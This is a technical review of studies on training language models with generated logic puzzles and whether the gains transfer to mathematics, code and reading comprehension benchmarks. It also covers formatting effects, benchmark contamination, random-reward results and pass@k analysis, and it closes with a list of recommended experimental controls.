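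Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleClone*, found clearer gains. They wrote templates for 86 puzzles and used a program to generate about 1,000 variants of each. Reinforcement learning on 74,354 of these variants raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 75.2% to 80.0% on MATH500, a set of 500 problems from MATH, and from 41.0% to 44.4% on OlympiadBench. On SATBench, a set of logic problems, the score rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. Some of the original puzzles came from school mathematics competitions and olympiads, so the generated tasks were more similar to the mathematics tests than Knights and Knaves puzzles are.

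Xiong and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on 3,574 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Fine-tuning helped about as much as reinforcement learning on MATH500, reaching 80.8%, and more on SATBench, reaching 70.0%. On BBEH-mini, a smaller version of BBEH, it lowered the score from 11.3% to 9.8%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 17.0%.

The model that imitated ScaleLogic proofs did much worse, probably because those proofs lacked the kind of search in DeepSeek-R1's solutions. But a model that imitates a stronger model may learn mathematics from it that is unrelated to the puzzles.

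### The starting model and the test setup

In *SynLogic*, Liu, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on generated logic puzzles. The smaller model trained on about 16,000 easier puzzles and the larger on about 33,000 harder ones. Both started as base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained to follow instructions. The table compares the results with the base models and with Qwen's own instruction-tuned ("Instruct") versions.

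| Benchmark | 7B base | 7B SynLogic | 7B Instruct | 32B base | 32B SynLogic | 32B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KOR-Bench | 11.6 | 48.1 | 38.6 | 10.9 | 62.2 | 54.7 |
| BBH | 45.2 | 66.5 | 62.7 | 58.4 | 85.8 | 84.5 |
| BBEH | 3.8 | 8.0 | 12.4 | 3.3 | 25.5 | 17.5 |
| MATH500 | 64.6 | 71.8 | 76.4 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 82.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 6.3 | 4.5 | 19.6 | 10.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 30.0 | 55.0 | 52.5 | 45.0 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

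The gains are very large over the base models but mostly modest over the Instruct models, and the 7B model scores lower than its Instruct counterpart on BBEH and MATH500. Neither comparison isolates the effect of training on the puzzles. A base model may fail many questions because it doesn't follow the instructions, a problem that almost any reinforcement learning would reduce. The Instruct models had other training, including in mathematics.

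The training tasks are also closer to the logic benchmarks than to the mathematics benchmarks. Liu and colleagues took some of their tasks from BBH and BBEH and wrote their own generators for them. They confirmed that no training problem was identical to a test problem, but some of the problem types are the same.

Even the score before training varies between papers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 76.4% on MATH500 in Liu and colleagues' tests and 75.2% in Xiong and colleagues'. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) reports 69.0%. All three used the same 500 problems, so differences in the prompt and other settings presumably caused the 7.4-point spread. That spread is larger than many reported gains from puzzles, so a trained model's score is comparable only with a starting score from the same setup.

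### Puzzles and programming

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, code and puzzles, separately and in combination. Their puzzle data included 5,400 Knights and Knaves puzzles. The table shows how training on only these puzzles changed the scores.

| Benchmark | Base, before | Base, after | Instruct, before | Instruct, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 56.4 | 68.4 | 69.0 | 73.2 |
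| Countdown | 1.1 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 34.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 23.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 70.1 | 60.4 | 82.9 | 74.4 |
| MBPP (code) | 64.8 | 51.8 | 62.8 | 62.8 |
| Zebra puzzles | 0.3 | 30.7 | 31.5 | 17.9 |

Both versions improved in mathematics, and the base model gained almost three times as much on MATH500 as the Instruct model. The AIME figures may be unreliable, because elsewhere the paper reports 10.0% instead of 20.0% for what seems to be the same trained base model, with all its other scores unchanged. This difference of three problems out of 30 is as large as the reported gain.

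Training on one logic puzzle also did not reliably help with another. The Instruct model became nearly perfect at Knights and Knaves but lost 13.6 points on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match people with houses, nationalities and other attributes.

The effect on code results varies with the starting model and the training puzzle. Training on Countdown, which a program can generate but the study counts as mathematics, cut the base model's HumanEval score from 70.1% to 23.8%, while the Instruct model lost only about 3 points. Training on human-written logic puzzles, with answers supplied by DeepSeek-R1, raised the base model's score to 74.4% but lowered the Instruct model's to 70.7%.

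Part of the drop in coding scores may come from the prompt rather than from lost programming ability. Li and colleagues trained and tested the models with a fixed template, the text that surrounds each question. After Knights and Knaves training, the base model scored 51.8% on MBPP with this template. It scored 64.4% with Qwen's usual template, close to its 64.8% before training, and 3.0% with no template.

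The Instruct model was even more sensitive to the template. After the same training, it scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's. Evaluators should test a trained model with both the training template and the one its users will have.

### Mixing puzzles with mathematics and code

Adding puzzles to other training data is closer to how developers would use them than training on puzzles alone. The table gives average scores for the base model in the study by Li and colleagues. Puzzle training here includes Knights and Knaves as well as the human-written puzzles.

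| Training data | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 67.5 | 9.1 |
| Mathematics | 47.5 | 64.2 | 22.4 |
| Puzzles | 29.5 | 71.4 | 62.0 |
| Code | 19.2 | 74.0 | 22.6 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.7 | 44.9 | 49.8 |
| Puzzles and code | 32.1 | 74.9 | 55.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 47.2 | 75.1 | 25.3 |
| All three | 49.8 | About 74 | 49.7 |

Adding puzzles to the mathematics training data raised the mathematics average by 2.2 points but lowered the code average by 19.3. Adding code data as well removed the loss. This drop is hard to predict from the separate runs, because training on mathematics alone lowered the code average by only 3 points and training on puzzles alone raised it by 4. The mathematics average also includes Countdown, which was in the mathematics training data, so the average partly reflects practice on that game.

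Liu and colleagues ran a similar pilot with Qwen2.5-7B-Base. One run used about 17,000 mathematics problems, and the other used those plus about 17,000 generated puzzles. After the same number of training steps, the two models did about equally well in mathematics, although only about half of the mixed run's training was on mathematics problems. The mixed model scored nearly 10 points higher on KOR-Bench, which tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules.

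The researchers also compared the runs at equal amounts of mathematics data, and the mixed model did better in mathematics. But it had trained for about twice as many steps by then, so the extra training could explain its lead. Their comparison of code alone with code and puzzles has the same problem.

Their large experiment is better controlled. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base for the same number of steps on 35,000 mathematics problems and 9,000 programming problems, with and without an additional 17,000 puzzles.

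| Benchmark | Without puzzles | With puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

The puzzles made up 28% of the mixed data, so the model had less practice with mathematics and code, but it still did at least as well in both. The gains outside logic are small, however. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a single score has a standard error of up to 3.5 points. The results suggest that the puzzles helped on logic benchmarks and did no visible harm elsewhere. This comparison is some of the most useful evidence for a developer, because the model without puzzles also had substantial reinforcement learning.

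### Fictional people and real questions

Generated data can also help with reading comprehension. A multi-hop question requires a reader to combine facts from several places. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, trained models on questions about invented people, such as naming the nephew of a friend of someone with a certain hobby. Each prompt included short articles on all 25 people in a fictional world. The researchers trained separate models on generated arithmetic problems and on two Reasoning Gym tasks, family relationships and Knights and Knaves.

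They tested the models on 500 questions from each of five existing datasets, most of them based on Wikipedia. The prompts contained the necessary paragraphs along with irrelevant ones, so the models did not have to recall facts. They scored the answers with F1, which gives partial credit for overlap with the correct answer. After training on the fictional people, Qwen3-0.6B improved by 56% to 131%, depending on the dataset. The other small models, with up to 4 billion parameters, also generally improved, and all four kinds of training data helped.

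The training worlds were fictional, so the models could not have learned facts from them that answered the test questions. Kabra and colleagues also checked the models' reasoning traces on two datasets that list the intermediate answers. As training progressed, more of the small models' traces contained those answers, even though the reward depended only on the final answer.

The table shows the effect of the arithmetic problems on HotpotQA, one of the five datasets. The format-only models earned a reward only for putting their answers in the required tags.

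| Model | Original | Format only | Imitating worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Each format-only and original score has a standard error of about 0.02. Format practice explains little of the smaller model's gain but reproduces more than half of the larger model's, although the researchers conclude that format training did not help the Qwen3 models. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rose from 0.02 to 0.43 with format rewards alone.

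Imitation raised Qwen3-0.6B's score on new arithmetic problems from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% after reinforcement learning. But it helped less on HotpotQA and slightly lowered the larger model's score.

The gains were less consistent for Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which started out stronger. This may mean the benefit shrinks as models improve, but the training was also worse because the researchers had to cut the number of rollouts per question from 16 to 8 for the 4B model and 4 for the 7B model to fit them in memory. With 4 rollouts per question and a 10% success rate, only 34% of groups contain both successes and failures.

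Training on real multi-hop questions worked better than training on generated, fictional ones, so the generated questions are most useful when real ones are scarce or too expensive to collect.

### Reasoning Core's matched comparisons

*Reasoning Core* compares four collections of generated tasks under the same conditions. The model, SmolLM3-3B-Base, was trained to complete text, without reinforcement learning. The baseline used only educational web pages and instruction data. The other setups replaced 20% of this data with generated problems and their answers. The table gives averages over five training runs.

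| Added collection | DROP | LogiQA | ARC-Challenge | BBH, algorithmic tasks | MMLU, 47 subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 43.6 | 42.9 |
| Reasoning Core | 41.7 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 45.3 | 43.6 |
| Reasoning Gym | 39.2 | 46.7 | 51.1 | 40.7 | 44.2 |
| SynLogic | 32.5 | 47.1 | 49.7 | 41.6 | 42.9 |
| Procedural Warmup | 31.3 | 47.7 | 49.1 | 42.3 | 42.1 |

DROP tests reading comprehension with some calculation, and LogiQA tests logic. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions and is unrelated to the ARC grid puzzles. MMLU covers general knowledge, but the version used here excludes mathematics, formal logic and computer science.

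Reasoning Core's gain of 8.6 points on DROP is far larger than the variation between runs. Its other gains are between 0.6 and 1.7 points. With five runs, these smaller gains are unlikely to be due to a lucky training run, but all five runs used the same test questions, so a different set might change the ranking. Three of the four collections lowered the BBH score, even though BBH's algorithmic tasks are the closest in the table to generated puzzles.

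This comparison is not neutral, because Reasoning Core ran it and had designed its tasks for this kind of training, with short answers in a standard form. Reasoning Gym and SynLogic were mainly for reinforcement learning, and their problems kept their original wording. The result is weak evidence about which collection is best for reinforcement learning.

Whether the training appears to help also depends on the measure. The model trained with SynLogic or Procedural Warmup assigned a slightly higher probability to the correct BBH answers than the comparison model did, but it answered fewer questions correctly.

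In the developers' short training runs on single Reasoning Gym tasks, tasks with grids and boards were generally among the worst to train on. These tasks often have long descriptions and short answers, and training on longer examples was associated with worse predictions of ordinary web text. Prompt and answer length explained nearly all of the worsening in web text prediction for grid tasks, but not their weak results on BBH. Sudoku and Futoshiki remained poor training tasks for BBH even after the developers accounted for length.

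Some models were also trained on the steps of correct algorithms for tasks such as parsing and finding paths in graphs. These models did worse on BBH and web text than models trained only on the answers, even when the total amount of training was equal. Shortening the traces of the steps did not change this.

These task rankings may not hold for another model. Rankings from two models in the same family, with 135 and 360 million parameters, put 88% of pairs of Reasoning Gym tasks in the same order. Rankings from the smaller of these models and OLMo-1B, which is from a different family, matched on 72% of pairs. For SynLogic tasks, the rankings from that second pair of models matched on only 35%, below the 50% expected by chance. Choosing tasks by their effect on a small model is therefore risky unless the larger model is closely related. Choosing tasks by a single benchmark is also risky.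 A mixture of only the 50 Reasoning Gym tasks that did best on a development set improved LogiQA but did worse than the full collection on most other tests.

*Reasoning Core* also compares its tasks with Reasoning Gym in reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was trained once on each collection, with the same settings and 200,000 examples. The Reasoning Core model ended at 38.6% on the algorithmic BBH tasks and 62.5% on MMLU. The Reasoning Gym model ended at 23.1% and 43.2%, and its MMLU score was lower than before training.

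MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the 19-point gap can't come from the choice of questions. But there was only one run per collection, so a single bad run could explain it, and the developers suspect instability. Other evidence supports their suspicion. In the supervised comparison, Reasoning Gym gave the best MMLU score of the four collections, and Stojanovski and colleagues trained the same Qwen model on Reasoning Gym tasks without losses on GSM8K or MATH. The failed run still shows that reinforcement learning on puzzles can damage a model's general performance. A developer could catch this early by testing general knowledge every few hundred steps.

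### Results by distance and model size

The table lists the main results in order, from the tests most similar to the training tasks to the least similar. Changes are in percentage points, except for HotpotQA, where they are in hundredths of F1. The 32B results compare training with and without puzzles, and the others compare a model before and after training unless noted.

| Test | Model size | Change | Source |
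|---|---|---|---|
| New task, same category | 3B | +2.0 to +11.7 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Other categories of generated task | 3B | −2.3 to +29.1 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| Zebra puzzles, after Knights and Knaves | 7B | Base +30.4, Instruct −13.6 | Li and colleagues |
| BBEH-mini | 7B | +5.7 | Xiong and colleagues |
| BBEH and KOR-Bench | 32B | +10.1 and +6.4 | Liu and colleagues |
| GSM8K | 3B | +0.5 for both models | Stojanovski and colleagues |
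| MATH | 3B | Llama +1.1, Qwen +9.7 | Stojanovski and colleagues |
| MATH500 | 7B | Base +12.0, Instruct +4.2 | Li and colleagues |
| MATH500 | 7B | +4.8 | Xiong and colleagues |
| AIME 2024 | 32B | +1.3 | Liu and colleagues |
| HumanEval | 7B | Base −9.8, Instruct −8.5 | Li and colleagues |
| LiveCodeBench | 32B | +1.2 | Liu and colleagues |
| HotpotQA | 0.6B and 1.7B | +12 and +7 | Kabra and colleagues |
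| DROP, supervised training versus none added | 3B | +8.6 | *Reasoning Core* |
| GPQA Diamond | 32B | +2.3 | Liu and colleagues |

A benchmark's similarity to the training task does not alone predict the size of the gain. Zebra puzzles are more like Knights and Knaves than competition mathematics is, but the Instruct model got worse at zebra puzzles and better at mathematics. The starting model seems to matter more. Gains are largest for base models and very small models, and shrink when the model has already been trained in reasoning or following instructions.

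These results make it hard to predict what the same tasks would do for a current large model. The 32-billion-parameter comparison started from a base model, and its gains in mathematics, code and science could have been due to chance. The two 14-billion-parameter models in the RACES experiments gained little from individual tasks and somewhat more from composed ones. ScaleLogic's gains were much larger but came in models with at most 8 billion parameters.

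## Finding the cause of a gain

A benchmark score can rise after puzzle training for at least five reasons, and several can apply at once. The table shows what results to expect from each one and which control can separate it from the others.

| Possible cause | What it predicts | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A new skill | The trained model solves fresh problems that the original model fails even in hundreds of attempts | Give both models many attempts and check their traces |
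| An existing skill, used more reliably | The trained model is right more often, but the original catches up when both get more attempts | Give both models many attempts |
| Better answer formatting | The gain shrinks when a more lenient program reads the same answers | Score the stored answers a second time |
| Longer reasoning | The gain shrinks when both models write the same total amount of text | Give the model with shorter traces more attempts |
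| A test that the original model had already seen | The score rises on old public problems but not on new ones | Test on freshly generated or newly published problems |

### Right answers in the wrong place

Formatting is the easiest cause to check because it requires no new training. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. On one multiple-choice question, the original model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put the letter B in a box, the usual LaTeX marker for a final answer. Both answers were right, but a scoring program that reads only boxes marks the first one wrong. On 500 questions from ARC-Challenge, the measured gain was 30.6 points with such a program, but only 9.8 points when the same outputs were scored by a program that accepted answers stated either in a box or in the text.

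Scoring programs copied from public code showed an average gain of 22.5 points across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice benchmarks. The gain fell to 4.0 points when Lyu's own program scored every output by the same rules, so formatting accounted for 82% of the original gain. That share was 77% when language models read the responses instead. Formatting explained almost none of the gain for a pair of 32-billion-parameter models, in which the original model already boxed its answers when the prompt asked for it.

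These models were trained on mathematics, but any reward that requires a fixed answer format could have the same effect. So when puzzle training raises scores on a multiple-choice benchmark such as MMLU, the answers need to be scored a second way before the gain counts as transfer.

The prompt can also make the original model look weaker than it is. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) put one problem with a worked solution into the prompt of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which raised the model's score on MATH500 from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Reinforcement learning on the same problem produced a higher score, so the prompt did not account for the whole gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with worked examples in its prompt, since adding them requires no training.

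### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards can help a model, which is unexpected if correct rewards work by teaching it to reason. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with GRPO, using five different rewards. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
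| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (a coin toss for each response) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The wrong-answer and random rewards nearly always failed to help the Llama and OLMo models that the researchers tried, and sometimes made them worse.

"Spurious Rewards" attributes much of the Qwen gain to a habit from pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 solutions, although it had no way to run the code. Solutions with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training with any of the five rewards made code more common. The increase was quick under four of them and more gradual under the random reward, where the share eventually reached 95.6%. Forcing the original model to begin with "Let's solve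 this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training.

A coin-toss reward pushes every response up as often as down, so it is less obvious why it would strengthen a habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of updates can move the probability of each token (a word or part of a word). With a limit of 20%, a token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can move freely between 0.4 and 0.6. Beyond either limit, only updates that would bring it back take effect. A token that starts at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can restrict it. On average, clipping therefore pushes likely tokens up. In runs without clipping, the steady rise in code use and accuracy disappeared, and results varied by chance from run to run.

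### Contamination and fresh arithmetic

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose a different explanation, that Qwen models had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each problem and measured the percentage of problems that each model completed word for word.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
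| MATH500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH500 problems. It could not complete problems from the two benchmarks that appeared after its release.

Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation to get problems that no model could have seen. It builds expressions of 1 to 20 steps from numbers up to 100, their fractions, squares and cubes, and the four basic operations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with 5 steps and, separately, on 700 with 10 steps. Correct rewards improved the results steadily, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

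This is good evidence that contamination inflated the MATH500 results, but the experiment changed more than contamination. Long decimal arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The correct reward also gave partial credit, because exact answers were too rare. It is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1),

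where a is the model's answer and b is the true one (a tiny constant that prevents division by zero is left out here). If the true value is 8,586 and the model answers 8,500, it earns about 0.495. Part of the improvement could therefore come from better estimates rather than exact calculation.

The prompt also affected the apparent gain. Qwen's official chat template lowered the original model's MATH500 score, and much of the gain only brought the model back to its score without the template.

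Other results are hard to explain by contamination alone. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) used random rewards to train a version of OLMo-2 on prompts that told it to solve a math problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The model can't have learned mathematics from these prompts, and it is not a Qwen model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also disputes the role of clipping, arguing that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's output is. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it unresolved because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

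### What this implies for puzzle results

The experiments by Li, Liu, Xiong and their colleagues all tested puzzle-trained Qwen2.5 models on MATH500. Puzzle training can't leak benchmark problems that the puzzles don't contain, but it could make a model better at retrieving answers it already had or at handling a template.

For example, Qwen2.5-7B gained 12 points on MATH500 after training on Knights and Knaves puzzles. Shao and colleagues found that the same model also improved clearly when they rewarded it for putting any answer in a box, or for giving wrong answers. Without a run that trains on the same puzzles with such a reward, we can't tell how much of the 12 points came from solving the puzzles. Training on Reasoning Gym raised MATH scores a lot for a Qwen model and very little for a Llama model. This is consistent with the gains coming from something other than solving the tasks,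 although the Llama model may have learned less.

In ScaleLogic, random and format-only rewards produced no gain on outside benchmarks, so this objection is much weaker there. But those controls don't rule out contamination entirely, because a model that learned to reason for longer might also recall more of the benchmark material it had already seen.

If an old benchmark is contaminated, nobody can tell from it how large the real gain is, though contamination doesn't show that the gain is false. A newer or generated test usually takes little effort to run.

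### More attempts and the sharpening debate

Pass@k helps distinguish a new skill from an existing one that the model now uses more reliably. It counts a problem as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving the problem within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems. The original model solves the first 10% of the time and the second 1% of the time. After training, the model solves the first 60% of the time and never solves the second.

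| Attempts | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 37.3% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 50.0% |

The trained model is over five times as good with one attempt but can solve only half of what the original model can. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models were ahead with few attempts, but the original models caught up and passed them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

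On AIME 2024, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that a trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning sharpens abilities the model already has and is limited by what the original model can do. They also found that fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve, while reinforcement learning did not.

A model may guess the right answer after enough attempts, so the researchers read the traces for GSM8K problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. The original model had solved 25 such problems, and at least one trace was sound for 24 of them. The same was true for 5 of 6 hard AIME problems. But when Wen and colleagues had a language model judge traces on a larger scale, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME at every number of attempts they tried. Contamination is another possible problem, since a Qwen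 model could also produce a memorized solution after many attempts.

The evidence that trained models only repeat what the original model would have written is more limited, since it comes from an analysis of 16 responses per model to each of two problems. Even if sharpening is all that happens, it can be very useful to a user who gets one answer, because a model may go from solving a problem once in 100 attempts to solving it most of the time.

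### New combinations of known skills

Generated tasks allow a cleaner test, because researchers can control what the model knows beforehand. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, used functions that transform strings. To illustrate, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, then g(f("cat")) is "tactac". The researchers first taught a model each function separately, without showing it any combinations. Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions then taught it to combine functions in ways it had not seen, including in chains of more than two. The ability carried over to a second kind of task when the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to predict the same data token by token did not produce these results.

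Later studies found that this works only if the model sometimes succeeds at the start. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each result feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts helped if the earlier supervised data included some two-part chains. Without those, it didn't help, even though the model could solve each part separately. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), reinforcement learning alone stayed below 3% accuracy on chains of four string functions. Supervised practice at combining functions raised accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%, with half the token budget of the run that used reinforcement learning alone.

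GRPO provides no learning signal when every rollout in a group fails, which would explain these results. A model can find the right way to join two functions by chance, but it is much less likely to get four in a row right that way.

Training on single skills doesn't reliably teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on generated mathematics problems that each required one of two skills. The models often exceeded 69% on each skill but failed in almost all cases on problems that required both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found the same gap, and also found that training on combined tasks improved the single skills. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on pairs of joined problems instead of single ones raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40.3% to 69.4%. In RACES, too, joined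 environments worked better than separate ones.

A model might solve longer problems just by repeating a learned pattern more times, so Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the structure of solutions as well as their length. They used the number game Countdown and represented each solution as a tree. The expression (a + b) × (c + d) is balanced because both sides of the multiplication contain an operation, while a − (b × (c − d)) is right-heavy because the other operations are all on the right of the first minus sign. Trained models solved problems with more numbers than in training and with tree shapes absent from training, so they had learned more than how to repeat a pattern. They mastered shallow balanced trees first and remained unreliable on right-heavy ones.

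### Problems that the original model never solves

A gain on problems that the original model never solves would be the hardest to explain as sharpening. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduces DELTA, a set of generated programming problems designed to look for such cases. One family of problems uses a small programming language based on Manufactoria, an old Flash game about testing robots. A family qualified only if the original model's pass@k on it was zero even at large k.

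GRPO has nothing to learn from in such a family when only complete solutions are rewarded. The researchers, from Berkeley RDI, therefore began with a denser reward that gave partial credit, then switched to the reward for complete solutions. Accuracy stayed close to zero for a long time, then rose abruptly until it was nearly perfect. The group concludes that reinforcement learning can find something new "only when trained wisely".

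A pass@k of zero doesn't prove that success was impossible. If a model fails one problem 128 times, its true success rate could still be about 2%. Failure across a whole family of problems is much stronger evidence. If the model fails all 128 attempts on each of 100 problems, its average success rate is probably below 0.03%. No practical amount of sampling would reveal a skill that rare, so "sharpening" would be a poor description of a later gain.

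DELTA and OMEGA also tested how far new skills extend, using the same three kinds of new problems. Exploratory problems are harder versions of the training problems, compositional ones combine skills, and transformative ones need a different strategy.

| Novelty | DELTA | OMEGA |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Solid gains | Gains that depend on how much harder the problems are |
| Compositional | Solid gains | Limited, mostly where the two skills are closely related |
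| Transformative | Persistent weakness | Accuracy near zero in most settings |

Neither study found much transfer to problems that need a new strategy, so a puzzle generator that varies only the size of its problems and how they are combined is unlikely to teach a model new strategies.

### From puzzles to olympiad mathematics

Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, give the most detailed account of a transfer from puzzles to mathematics. They started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model that had already learned mathematics but had not been trained with reinforcement learning. They then trained it only on four grid puzzles (Bridges, Pattern, Undead and Galaxies), none of which it initially solved.

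The original model failed at the puzzles, which left reinforcement learning nothing to build on, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on correct solutions written by a DeepSeek reasoning model. They then applied two versions of reinforcement learning. The plain version rewarded solved puzzles and gave partial credit for correct cells. The other added a small novelty bonus for correct solutions containing steps that the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to produce.

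They tested each model with 32 attempts per problem. OlymMATH-Hard has 100 problems at olympiad level. The scores are in percent.

| Model | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After puzzle fine-tuning | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
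| With novelty bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

Of the 20-point gain in pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard, 7 points came from supervised fine-tuning and 13 from reinforcement learning with the bonus. Reinforcement learning without the bonus added only 6 points. On AIME 2025, fine-tuning produced almost all of the gain.

The total gain is too large to be chance, but it is less certain how much each of the two reinforcement learning versions contributed. The novelty version solved 16 problems that the plain version missed, and missed 9 that the plain version solved, so the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 5 points. The advantage of the plain version over fine-tuning is about as uncertain. Maniparambil and colleagues also report the novelty version at the training step where it did best in mathematics, which tends to favor lucky results.

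A problem counts as solved if at least one of 32 attempts is correct. The fine-tuned model gave 86 correct answers in 3,200 attempts, the plain version 91 and the novelty version 104. Reinforcement learning barely increased the number of correct answers but spread them over more problems. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 32 attempts will include a success 48% of the time, so another 32 attempts per problem would solve a somewhat different set of problems.

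To find out how the reasoning had changed, the researchers cut the traces into short passages. A small language model sorted the passages into nine types, such as computing, checking, proposing a hypothesis and backtracking. The table gives averages per trace on OlymMATH-Hard.

| Measure | Original | Fine-tuned | Plain | Novelty bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
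| Backtracking | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Longest run of setting up, computing and checking | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 4.1 |

Fine-tuning on puzzles led the model to start using hypotheses and backtracking in mathematics. Plain reinforcement learning then made it pursue one approach for longer and abandon approaches less often. The novelty bonus restored some of the lost flexibility. In one example, the model trained without the bonus found a lower bound for an expression, derived that the expression could never reach it, and still gave it as the minimum. The model trained with the bonus dropped a similar first guess and found the true minimum.

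The researchers suggest that such recoveries explain the bonus's extra gain, but the recoveries account for few of the successes. On the 16 problems that only the novelty version solved, passages combining a hypothesis with backtracking appeared in 3 of its 24 correct traces (12.5%) and 8 of its 488 wrong ones (1.6%).

Longer reasoning is a strong alternative explanation for the gain from fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model's traces contained 19.6 passages on average, seven times as many as the original model's 2.8. If the passages were about equally long, the original model could have made 224 attempts with the text that the fine-tuned model used for 32. The comparison gave each model 32 attempts, so it can't show whether the original model would have caught up if given 224.

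The fine-tuning data also came from DeepSeek, a much stronger model, so the original model may have learned DeepSeek's general way of working. If so, DeepSeek's solutions to some other non-mathematical task might have helped as much. Reinforcement learning used no further solutions from DeepSeek, so the smaller gain it produced is better evidence that practice on puzzles itself helps. All the results come from one model and one family of training algorithms.

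### The smallest set of controls

A claim that puzzle training improved reasoning elsewhere needs at least these controls. Three of them need no extra training.

1. **Give the original model a fair test.** Use its best prompt, with a few worked examples, and score both models with a program that accepts an answer wherever it appears.
2. **Use a test that the original model can't have seen.** Generate new problems or use ones published after its training data ends. If only an old benchmark is available, check whether the model can complete its questions from their first halves.
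3. **Compare the models at equal amounts of text.** Plot pass@k against the total number of tokens, so that longer traces don't count as better reasoning. To claim a new skill, continue to at least several hundred attempts and check a sample of the successful traces.
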